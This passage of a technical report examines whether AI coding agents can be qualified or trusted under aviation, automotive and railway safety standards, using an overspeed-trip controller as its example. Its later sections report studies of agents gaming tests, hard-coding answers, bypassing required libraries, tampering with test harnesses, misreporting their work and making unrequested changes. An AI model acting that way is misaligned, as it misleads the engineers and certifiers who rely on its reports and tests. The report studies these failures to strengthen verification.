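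At TQL-4, the operational requirements must also be complete, verifiable and consistent. The developer adds a second, more detailed set of requirements, which includes how the tool responds to errors, and tests must cover the whole set. TQL-3 also requires the tool's source code to be accurate, consistent and in line with a coding standard. The strictest levels add more objectives and more independent checking, so qualifying a TQL-1 tool resembles certifying Level A software.

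*FTP1009*, a clarification from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, confirms that from TQL-4 upwards, the tools used to develop or verify a tool also need qualification, unless someone verifies their output.

### The equivalents in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 61508 divides support tools into three classes, which UL's *IEC 61508 Why tool qualification* (2024) illustrates with examples:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can end up in the executable code. A text editor is one, and so is a requirements tool that generates no code.
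- T2 tools help with testing or verification. They can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one. Static analysers and coverage tools belong here.
- T3 tools produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code, as an optimising compiler does.

An agent that writes code is a T3 tool. Clause 7.4.4 of the software part requires evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or manual. If the developer has no such evidence, the standard requires effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause in the finished system.

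ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, assigns a tool confidence level (TCL) based on whether a tool malfunction could introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected, and how confident the developer is of preventing or detecting the tool's errors, as Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains. A tool that could neither introduce nor miss a safety-related error gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. A tool that could do either also gets TCL1 if that confidence is high, but it gets TCL2 if confidence is medium and TCL3 if it is low.

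ISO 26262 would let a developer use an agent unqualified if other checks would very probably catch its errors. To justify that judgment, someone has to know what errors the agent might make. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* (Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch) treats identifying each tool's potential failures as the central task, and one of its two strategies starts from the tool's functions. This works for a program that merges two files, but for an agent whose function is to write software, the list of potential errors would include every mistake a programmer can make.

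### How a code generator meets these demands

An engineer could draw the overspeed trip as a diagram with a few blocks. One block compares the speed with 3,600 rpm, another counts consecutive high samples and resets after a low one, and the last opens the contactor when the count reaches three. A code generator has a fixed rule for each type of block. Its rule for the counter might produce an "if" statement that either adds one to the count or sets it to zero.

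The generator's supplier can therefore write operational requirements for each block and rules for connecting the blocks. Engineers can draw an unlimited number of diagrams, but the generator builds the code for each from the same limited set of rules. Tests of those rules are therefore evidence about diagrams nobody has drawn yet. A given release always turns the same diagram into the same code. If a user finds a defect, the supplier can issue a notice naming the block and the setting to avoid.

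Ansys sells a generator of this kind, SCADE, which is qualified to the highest level. According to Ansys' *Your Guide to Implementing DO-178C Standard*, qualification removes the need for detailed manual code reviews and for tests that compare the model with the code. Engineers still have to check that the diagram is right, but it is smaller than the code and easier for a motor specialist to read.

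A compiler could meet DO-330's requirements in much the same way, because the definition of the programming language describes what each construct means. Aviation developers have relied on compilers for decades, but they seldom qualify these complicated tools. Instead, they verify the compiler's output by running their tests on the executable object code. At Level A, they also look for object code that they cannot trace directly to the source.

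### Why a general-purpose agent fails them

No grammar defines which requests to an agent are legal or what each one means. Testing an agent on one request therefore provides much less evidence about the next request than testing a code generator on one block provides about other diagrams.

The operational requirements are a more serious difficulty. For a general-purpose agent, they would have to read something like "produce code that satisfies the request". To check the agent against this for the overspeed trip, an engineer has to work out what the trip requirement means and whether the program satisfies it, but that is the work of establishing C3, which qualification was supposed to make easier. A generator's supplier can do this work once, in advance, for each rule, whereas with an agent somebody has to repeat it for every request. By then the output has been verified, and section 12.2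 no longer requires qualification. A developer could instead measure the agent's success rate on a sample of tasks, but that is statistical evidence, and DO-330 requires evidence that the tool complies with its requirements.

At the stricter levels, the model is a further obstacle. The scaffold around it has ordinary source code, which engineers could write to a coding standard and review. But the model consists of billions of numbers that a training program adjusted, and no reviewer can check them for accuracy and consistency by reading them. By the reasoning in FAS's clarification, the training program would also need qualification unless somebody verified those numbers, which are its output.

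Configuration control is difficult because many agents run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier may replace the model. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches C code for errors, describes an acute tension between DO-330 and rapid development even for a conventional research tool, because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification. A coding agent that gets a new model every few months would hardly ever be qualified.

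The handling of known problems also fails for agents. Users of a code generator know what to avoid if the listed problem is "miscounts when the reset input is left unconnected". A fair description of an agent's fault might be "sometimes misreads time limits", which doesn't identify the requests that will trigger it.

A developer could narrow the task until it met DO-330's requirements. The agent might accept only sentences of the form "when X exceeds Y in N consecutive samples, do Z within T", and testers could then write a verifiable requirement for each slot. But a few hundred lines of conventional code could then translate those sentences more reliably. It might make more sense for the developer to have the agent write that translator, then to verify it once and qualify it instead of the agent.

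### Repeatability and correctness

Practitioners most readily object that an agent's output varies. In its slides *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), ELISA, a project that works on using Linux in safety-related systems, describes AI results as probabilistic approximations that do not really fit the predictability expected in qualification. ELISA also asks how the AI was trained and whether anyone can estimate its false positives and false negatives or explain its decisions. It concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

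Variation is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. A developer can store the model's weights, fix the random seed (the number that starts the random choices), and keep the prompt, the scaffold and the repository unchanged. Some variation may remain because computers round when they add, which can make the result depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, whereas (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A server may add numbers in a different order when it groups its work differently. If two candidate words are nearly tied, the resulting difference can change which one the model picks. Careful engineering can remove this effect too.

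The result would be a repeatable agent, but not necessarily a correct one. An agent is repeatable if it produces the same program every time it is given the same request. It is correct if, for every request within its intended use, the program it produces satisfies the request. An agent that always counts the 50 ms from the wrong moment is repeatable but incorrect. A generator that chose its variable names at random could produce a different file on every run, and all its programs could still be correct.

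The assurance case seldom depends on producing the same code again, because the developer already has the finished code. Repeatability does let an investigator reproduce a faulty run and an auditor confirm that a file came from the logged session. In *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716, the European electrotechnical standards committee CENELEC recommends considering repeatability. It advises users of tools whose models change to record the versions of the models and data, and to think about keeping local copies in case the supplier discontinues the tool.

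Fixing the seed can hide a fault in the requirement. If five runs with different seeds produce code that starts the 50 ms at two different points, the developer learns that the requirement is ambiguous. With a fixed seed, all five runs would choose the same point, and the developer might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### Leaving the agent unqualified

Most practitioners who have written about qualifying agents leave them unqualified and verify everything they produce. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualification "currently not feasible" for language models and proposes tracing every item they generate and recording whether someone has reviewed it. Qt Group's *AI-Powered Software Development, Done Right* (2026) argues that the duty to verify code is the same wherever it came from, and that standards hold people and organisations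 responsible rather than tools.

DO-178C already permits this, since section 12.2 exempts a tool whose output someone verifies. C1 then covers only the ordinary tools, and the other five claims have to carry what it would have carried for the agent:

- For C2, reviewers must find every requirement that the agent misread and every behaviour that it added, because no specification of the agent rules them out.
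- For C3, tests and analysis must be as thorough as for handwritten code at the same level, without the savings that a qualified generator brings.
- For C4, the developer needs checkers who are unlikely to repeat the agent's mistakes, which is harder to show if another model does the checking.
- For C5, the records must show which files the agent produced, from which instructions, and who reviewed them.
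- For C6, the hashes must show that the reviewed version is the released one, since an agent can rewrite an approved file in seconds.

The exemption covers only output that somebody verifies. If the agent runs the tests and reports that they all passed, and the developer accepts the report, the agent is acting as a verification tool and falls under at least criterion 3. A developer can avoid this by having a separate test program run the tests and record the results where the agent cannot alter them.

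The exemption in Section 12.2 treats an unqualified tool much like a human programmer, in that neither has to be trustworthy as long as the checks are complete. But the flight record does not show that the checks would catch an agent's faults as well as a human's. A developer who verifies an agent's code exactly as DO-178C prescribes complies with the standard, but may still have less reason for confidence in the code than if a good engineer had written it.

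Verifying an agent's code may cost more than the agent saves by writing it. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* argues that AI assistants generate safety-critical code faster than teams can produce the evidence to justify it. Suppose that writing the code takes 10% of a project's budget and verifying it takes 50%. An agent that writes the code for free saves 10%, but this saving disappears if verification becomes a fifth more expensive. That might well happen, because reviewers have no author to question and may have to read code that is longer than necessary. A qualified generator is attractive because it reduces the cost of verification, whereas an unqualified agent reduces only the cost of writing the code.

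Seres replies that continuous automatic checking of the engineering data offsets the cost of the additional reviews. Both companies have an interest in the answer, since Jama Software sells requirements management and Seres's company, Astra Labs, is developing a process-assurance product. Nobody appears to have published a measured comparison. Whether the checking offsets the cost will depend on how much of the verification can be automated with tools that developers can trust, such as proof checkers.

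*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a toolchain for ISO 26262 that takes automation much further. AI tools design the architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews, with only a few human interventions. Conventional measures such as static analysis and code coverage validate the output. Slotosch describes the concept as mainly theoretical, and these measures seem too weak to validate so much AI-generated work. Static analysis finds certain kinds of defect and coverage shows which code the tests have executed, but neither would reveal that the 50 ms starts at the wrong moment.

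*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) sorts engineering uses of language models by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work and how observable the resulting artifact is. Source code is highly observable, since anyone can read it. The paper also warns against excessive reliance on these tools and unjustified rejection of them. Excessive reliance is the bigger danger for a plan that depends on verifying everything, because reviewers who have approved hundreds of good changes may read the next one less carefully.

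### What regulators and standards bodies have said by late 2026

Regulators and standards committees have written far more about machine-learned components in products than about AI that writes conventional code. Ladkin stated in July 2025 that the main standards make no provision for AI-written code. This is still true of most of the published texts, but several drafts now address such code.

EASA has come closest to a general answer among aviation regulators. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, it proposes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output, and that an organisation relying on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is essentially the rule in section 12.2, with an explicit requirement for independence. The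 paper describes an approach for AI-based tools in general, so it does not specify what evidence would qualify a coding agent.

EASA's first formal rulemaking proposal on AI, from November 2025, sets out general standards for AI systems that assist people or work with them, rather than for the qualification of development tools. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to comments on the proposal. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for a later extension, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations). *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work.

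The FAA's 2017 circular does not mention AI, so an American developer who follows it would apply section 12.2 to an agent as to any other tool. EUROCAE and SAE, an engineering standards body, are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aviation products that contain machine learning. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists it for publication at the end of 2026.

The European space standards organisation ECSS issued a machine learning handbook in November 2024, and Seres draws on the handbook's quality criteria to judge language models. Seres also recommends that every project declare its use of language models in its software product assurance plan. This recommendation is a supplier's proposal, not an ECSS rule.

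The railway draft is the most explicit about code. CENELEC lists generating code from natural-language specifications as an example of generative AI and notes that tools of all three classes, T1 to T3, can use AI techniques. It also clarifies that the standard's table of architecture techniques, which includes an entry on AI, does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code. The amendment adds no technical requirements, so a railway developer would still have to justify an agent under the existing rules for T3 tools.

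Car makers have less guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. The third edition of ISO 26262 is due in 2027. The AI changes described in UL's *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) adapt the software requirements to machine learning.

The committees around IEC 61508 have gone further, mostly in separate documents. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, includes the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions in its scope. The scope that BSI, the British standards body, has published for its successor, the ISO/IEC 22440 series, also covers using AI to verify those functions. The series is therefore broader than Ladkin's description of it as a document about enclosing neural networks. ELISA reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix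 could eventually give developers criteria written for AI tools, but anyone who wants to rely on an agent's unverified code will still need a way to specify what the agent must produce.

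## Requirements, traceability and behaviour nobody asked for

Claim C2 in the overspeed example is that the requirements are right and the code does nothing beyond them. Reviewers check both parts by following the documents from the system requirements down to the code. Here the system requirement might be that the motor must lose power before the shaft reaches a dangerous speed. The high-level requirement sets the three samples and the 50 ms, and low-level requirements add details such as when the counter resets.

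DO-178C defines low-level requirements as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information" (quoted in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). These should leave a programmer no behaviour to decide, but an agent that receives only the high-level requirement has to decide quite a lot of it.

Traceability is a record of the links between these levels. Reviewers follow the links down to find omissions and up to find additions. A link records only that two items are related, so a reviewer still has to read both and judge whether the lower one satisfies the upper one. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) similarly distinguishes knowing how items relate from knowing whether the evidence justified going ahead.

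The overspeed counter needs a starting value when the controller powers up, but the system requirements do not mention a counter. "The count starts at zero" is therefore a derived requirement. The safety engineers need to see it because their hazard analysis could not have covered it. For example, if the controller restarts while the shaft is already turning too fast, the count starts again from zero and the trip comes later.

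Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction uses the warrant that correct software is safe. That warrant relies partly on this handover, so it does not cover behaviour that a developer adds without recognising it as a derived requirement.

### An invalid sample

Suppose electrical noise sometimes makes the speed sensor mark a sample as invalid. The requirement is to trip after three consecutive samples above 3,600 rpm, but it does not specify what happens when an invalid sample falls between two high ones. An agent could handle this in at least three ways. The table shows when each version triggers a trip, counting from the first high sample or, in the last column, from the first invalid one. In the middle two columns, the shaft stays above the limit throughout.

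| An invalid sample... | Only the second sample is invalid | Every third sample is invalid | The sensor fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| resets the count | 40 ms | Never | Never |
| leaves the count unchanged | 30 ms | 30 ms | Never |
| counts as high | 20 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms, even at normal speed |

If the shaft gains 10 rpm every millisecond, the first version lets it run 200 rpm faster than the third after a single bad sample. A loose connector that spoils every third sample would disable the first version. The third version avoids this, but three bad readings will stop a healthy motor. That could be dangerous if the motor drives a cooling pump, so someone who knows the machine has to choose between the versions.

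The agent may make this choice without writing any code for it. If the sensor's driver reports an invalid sample as 0 rpm, the obvious program resets the count, because 0 is not above 3,600. If the driver reports 65,535, the same program counts the sample as high. Every line of that program traces to the requirement, so tracing the code back to the requirements reveals nothing extra. A tester who tries abnormal inputs might notice that the requirement doesn't specify the expected result, but an agent that writes the tests may take whatever its own code does as the expected result.

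### How often agents ask

Choices like this are common in code from language models. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examined 180 programs generated from incomplete prompts. The programs averaged 11 lines and contained an average of 3.8 decisions that the prompt had not settled, such as what to return when there is no answer. A tool that read only comments and documentation recovered 18% of these decisions, even under lenient scoring. GPT-4o compiled the list of decisions, but two developers checked 111 of them and agreed that 110 were real. A reviewed requirements document would leave fewer gaps than these prompts did.

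Agents could ask about the gaps but seldom do. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 419 programming tasks with known gaps and let them ask up to five questions on each. On average, the models asked 19% of the questions they needed to. GPT-5.5 asked only 15%, although 59% of the questions it did ask were necessary. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better at higher effort.

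*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for why agents guess instead of asking. Most benchmarks supply complete instructions and reward only a correct result, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks. This habit can be changed, since training a fairly small model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its success rate.

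Coding agents do much better on tasks with missing requirements when they ask the client questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000, and removed some of the requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of the tasks when it asked no questions, and on 49% when it was told to ask and a simulated client answered. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, reached 67% with questions. The models later gave incorrect explanations of between 3% and 6% of the missing requirements that the client had fully disclosed.

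*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread the developer's intent, and in 44% of those misreadings the developer had left out something important. The data exclude choices that the developer failed to notice, and those choices matter most for C2.

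### Additions to the task

Agents also do things that no requirement mentions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that, at the highest rates in its benchmark, they made unintended changes to function bodies in 59% of coding cases and altered code they should have preserved in 21.5%. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three models in conversations where the user only asked "how" or "why" without requesting a change. Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. Across all their scenarios, however, the average overreach was small, at 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

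Even a review can lead an agent to add code outside the task. In a case from *Adversarial Review* (2026), the task was to add one argument to a function that writes tables. An agent working alone did it in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In a second attempt, a reviewing agent asked what would happen if a user called a separate read function. The main agent then wrote a new read function, which nobody had requested, and removed a variable that other code used, and this version failed.

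Additions that look cautious are harder to reject. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and agent versions of the same functions that had passed the same tests. An agent then tried to make a further change to each version. It usually succeeded less often on the agent's version, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Differences in input validation and error handling were the clearest warning signs that the change would succeed only on the human version. The decision about an invalid speed sample also belongs in that kind of code. The study used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

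An extra check on the speed signal may well be a good idea, but it is still a derived requirement. A routine that discards "implausible" readings above 5,000 rpm could discard the readings that should stop the motor.

### Requirements written after the code

An agent can finish the program and then write low-level requirements that describe it. Those requirements will match the code perfectly, whatever the program does. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) contains a prompt that instructs a model to summarise the requirements from a piece of code and leave out the code details, so the result reads like a requirement written before the code. The prompt is intended to help train software that finds trace links.

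Writing requirements after the code is not forbidden. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* points out that developers may define requirements, write code and then go back to the requirements. But when an agent writes the requirements from the code, a match between the two is not evidence that the code is right. Suppose 20% of routines contain a wrong choice, and requirements written beforehand match 95% of the sound routines and 30% of the wrong ones. A match then lowers the chance of a wrong choice from 20% to about 7%. If the agent writes the requirements from the code, every routine matches and the chance stays at 20%.

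Such requirements can still help a reviewer. A faithful description would include the sentence "an invalid sample resets the count", and a reviewer could find that it has no source in the high-level requirements. This works only if the agent labels the sentence as derived, and the agent may instead link it to "three consecutive samples", which looks reasonable at a glance. File dates do not help much either, since an agent can write the requirement and the code within the same minute.

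### Building to the test

An explicit requirement can also go unmet if nobody checks it. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two Microsoft coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework. The instructions required a reusable library, meaning a component that other programs could call, and ruled out a one-piece demonstration. The original table served as the specification, so the agents had no ambiguous wording to interpret.

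The researchers wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour. The tests had to run on a demonstration program because the table must be on screen before it can be clicked. Each of the two agents worked three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In one condition the agents could not run the tests. In the other two they could run them and see which ones failed, but could not read the test code. In one of these two, the instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal.

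The six runs without access to the tests all produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the agent had put some of the behaviour in the demonstration program, and the library either lacked that behaviour or contained an unused version of it. GPT-5.5 did this in five of its six runs and Claude in two. One run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. In the twelfth run, the agent never ran the tests, and it delivered a real library that passed 161.

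Ma and colleagues confirmed that the code was unused by disabling it. When they disabled the library's column-resizing code in one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they repeated the experiment on a Claude run that did use its library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. Yet GPT-5.5's closing messages described the libraries as complete and listed services that the libraries lacked or the demonstrations never used.

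This was one task with two agents, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. The result matters for C2 because a downward trace could have passed. In several runs, a reviewer tracing the sorting requirement would have found sorting code in the library and a passing test, but the test had exercised different code. Disabling code in this way would also be a good check on trace links in general. If a developer disables the routine that supposedly counts the speed samples and the trip tests still pass, the link is false.

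### Human programmers make silent choices too

Human programmers also fill gaps in requirements without telling anyone, which is partly why derived requirements exist. The studies above give no comparable rate for people, so agents may not make more silent choices per line than people do. The differences are in the process surrounding those choices.

One difficulty is volume. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which six to eight agents worked in parallel and made about 200 recorded changes a day. One engineer could not review them all directly, and quality fell as the system grew. Even at a tenth of the rate Wu found, a program of 50,000 lines would contain nearly 1,800 unstated decisions.

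A human colleague may also remember, months later, that the count resets because the sensor's supplier promised never to send two invalid samples in a row. An agent's session will have ended by then, and its vendor may have replaced the model. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 software delivery platforms and found none that by default records a cryptographic fingerprint of the model version, instructions and tools together. Developers who have not set up such a record may be unable to show which agent made the choice.

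The third difference is that an agent can easily produce a reason for a decision afterwards. Asked why the count resets, it will usually offer a sensible engineering argument, whether or not that argument influenced the decision. In 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent had misreported its own work. One advantage agents have over people is that a developer can keep the full log of a session. If the agent cites the sensor's manual but the log shows that it never opened the file, the explanation is worthless.

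### Recording the decisions

The most direct remedy is to make the agent record each decision as a derived requirement. For the invalid sample, the record might read, "An invalid sample leaves the count unchanged. Alternatives: reset the count, or count the sample as high. Implemented in the sampling routine. Awaiting safety review." Wu's system produces similar records. Its best combination of openly available models scored 0.66 on a measure that averages the share of listed decisions that were real and the share of real decisions that were listed. If the two kinds of error are equally common, about a third of the real decisions are missing. GPT-4o scored 0.81, but it had drafted the list it was scored against.

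*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes an assistant that asks the programmer to make decisions during the work and links each answer to a specification of how the code should behave. Links between requirements and code tend to go out of date as the code changes. *ReqToCode* (2026) addresses this by generating program elements directly from the official requirements. This keeps the links up to date, but it cannot show that the linked code is correct.

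Fang and colleagues propose a way to find the questions that matter. Given a possible question and two plausible answers, a model writes three programs for each answer, and the method runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups consistently behave differently on some input. For the overspeed trip, the sequence high, invalid, high, high would separate "reset the count" from "leave it unchanged", because only the second version trips. With this method, the models asked 38% of the necessary questions, up from 19%. Without the five-question limit, its list covered about half of the necessary questions, but roughly four in five of the listed questions were unnecessary. A safety project can probably handle that many questions, but it cannot assume that the necessary questions missing from the list are unimportant.

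Clear limits on the task help in some cases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing a statement of what the user had consented to raised the rate of out-of-scope actions by Anthropic's Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. But in Ma and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 bypassed the library despite an explicit instruction to build one. In *Agentic Agile-V*, Koch (2026) recommends that agents work only from a reviewed brief that lists what to build and what is out of scope, and that safety-related code come with traceable requirements and independent tests. Koch has not measured the effect of these recommendations.

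Some indirect evidence supports using a reviewed brief. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the complete requirements at the start, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 49% when it had to ask for them. For the overspeed trip, a safety engineer would decide what should happen when a sample is invalid and add one sentence to the requirement before the agent starts.

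## Test results when the author works towards the tests

Claim C3 in the overspeed example is that the code satisfies its requirements, and most projects support it mainly with tests. A test of the trip gives the program a series of speed samples and checks whether the contactor responds as required. A pass shows that the program behaved correctly on that series. Any conclusion about other inputs is an inference, which is weaker if the author wrote the program to pass those particular tests.

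### Requirements-based tests and structural coverage

Under DO-178C, testers derive their tests from the requirements, because a tester who starts from the code tends to confirm whatever it does. They try both normal and abnormal inputs, such as a reading far outside a sensor's range. A coverage tool then records which parts of the program the tests executed. If some lines never ran, the developer must find out why. The tests may have missed a requirement, or the lines may do something that no requirement mentions.

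DO-178C adds statement coverage at Level C, decision coverage (both outcomes of every decision) at Level B, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at Level A. IEC 61508 grades similar measures by SIL and highly recommends MC/DC only at SIL 4.

Suppose a larger version of the controller opens the contactor if three high samples have arrived while the trip is armed, or if somebody has pressed the emergency stop. The decision has the form "(A and B) or C", and four tests achieve MC/DC:

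| Test | A: three high samples | B: trip armed | C: emergency stop pressed | Contactor opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 executes the command that opens the contactor, which may be enough for statement coverage. Adding test 2 gives decision coverage, but a program that ignored whether the trip was armed would pass both. For MC/DC, each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. Tests 1 and 2 are such a pair for A, tests 1 and 3 for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Testing every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

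None of these measures can reveal code that nobody wrote. Suppose an agent overlooks the three-sample rule in the original requirement, and its program opens the contactor as soon as one sample exceeds 3,600 rpm. A tester runs two tests:

- After three samples of 3,650 rpm, the contactor must be open within 50 ms.
- After three samples of 3,500 rpm, the contactor must still be closed.

The program passes both tests. They execute every statement and exercise both outcomes of its only decision, and because that decision has a single condition, they also achieve MC/DC. However, one noisy reading will still stop the motor. The sequence 3,650, 3,650, 3,590, 3,650 exposes the fault, but only a tester who reads the requirement closely will think to try it.

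Coverage is better at finding added code. If the agent had added a routine that closes the contactor again, tests derived from the requirements would probably never run it, and the coverage report would list its lines as unexecuted. But an agent that writes its own tests can easily include one for the extra routine, so somebody has to confirm that every test traces to a genuine requirement.

### Why the author's aim matters

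Testers try a few dozen inputs and draw a conclusion about billions. A program that mishandles 10% of the possible inputs will pass 30 randomly chosen tests only about 4% of the time, because 0.9³⁰ is roughly 0.04, so passing all 30 is good evidence that a program mishandles fewer than 10%. But this calculation assumes that the choice of tests has nothing to do with where the program goes wrong. If the author can see the 30 tests and keeps changing the program until they all pass, the final program will pass them even if it still mishandles 10% of the possible inputs.

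Human programmers also change their code when a test fails, but the inference has worked reasonably well for them because they usually repair the cause. A person who sees the contactor open on 3,650, 3,650, 3,590, 3,650 will add the missing reset, which also corrects a huge number of other sequences. An agent may do the same, or it may add a special case for that one sequence. Researchers call the second response specification gaming, reward hacking or cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cheating" without implying that a model means to deceive.

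Training is one likely reason agents do this. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a coding model with test results as the reward. An automated review of the model's working logs classed 30% of them as overfitting to the visible tests and about 8% as tampering with the software that runs the tests. These attempts passed less often than average, so the model may have used such shortcuts mainly on tasks it found hard.

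The Qwen team then added a monitor that penalised shortcuts during training. On three benchmarks, passes obtained through shortcuts fell from an average of 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40% to 61%. Gaming is therefore not inevitable in capable agents. However, these figures come from the same monitor, so they exclude any shortcut it missed.

### The evaluation gap

A simple way to measure the problem is to write two sets of tests for one specification and show the agent only one set. The evaluation gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests. A program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

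*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test checked one feature, and the hidden tests combined features as real users would, according to the specification. For a database, separate visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. A reference program for each task passed both sets, which showed that the hidden tests were passable.

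Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the search procedure used with it. The largest gap in any run was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the trend is a reason to doubt that good results on an overspeed trip would extend to a full flight control system.

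In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex was asked to write a C compiler and instead stored the answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The table would probably do well on structural coverage too, since its lookup routine is short and every test runs it.

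Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent that tries to make the features work together and fails gets the same score as one that cheats. For C3, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also argues that a test is no longer valid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent.

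Showing the agents more of the tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points. Giving the agents more time did not reliably help either. In an earlier experiment by the same group, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The visible score improved without any real improvement on 26% of tasks after 10 rounds of revision, and on 58% after 100.

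### Where the gap nearly disappeared

Other results are much better. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems and test files they could read and edit, and held back up to ten tests per problem. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Codex, running GPT-5, passed all the visible tests 114 times, and in 112 of those cases it also passed all the hidden ones. The figures were 92 and 91 for Google's Gemini CLI, and 70 and 64 for Claude Code, which was running the older Sonnet 4.

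The remaining nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these, the three agents hard-coded answers to the tests in 22% to 44% of cases, compared with 0% to 2.1% on the clear problems. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the difference suggests that careful requirements and correct tests prevent a good deal of gaming.

Program size and the choice of hidden tests probably explain the difference from SpecBench. EvilGenie used short, self-contained problems, and its hidden tests were a random sample from the same set as the visible ones, so almost any general solution would pass both. SpecBench used much larger programs, and its hidden tests were of a different kind from the visible ones. Large safety projects are similar in size to SpecBench's programs, and their requirements are at best about as clear as those of EvilGenie's clear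 problems. Neither study tested large programs with clear requirements.

Zhao and colleagues examined one large program with a precise specification, a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had tested it against a suite of more than 900 C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, neither of which had guided its development. On valid programs that combined several features, it passed over 97%, almost the same as on the visible tests. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The developers' suite had included no invalid programs. DO-178C's tests of abnormal inputs are meant to prevent this kind of omission, which could also let the software in the overspeed example accept an invalid speed sample.

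### Tests that contradict the requirement

A tester might mistakenly write a test that requires the contactor to open after two high samples instead of three. A correct program fails this test, and the failure leads someone to the mistake. If the agent instead changes the program until it passes, the code and the test are both wrong, but the record shows a pass.

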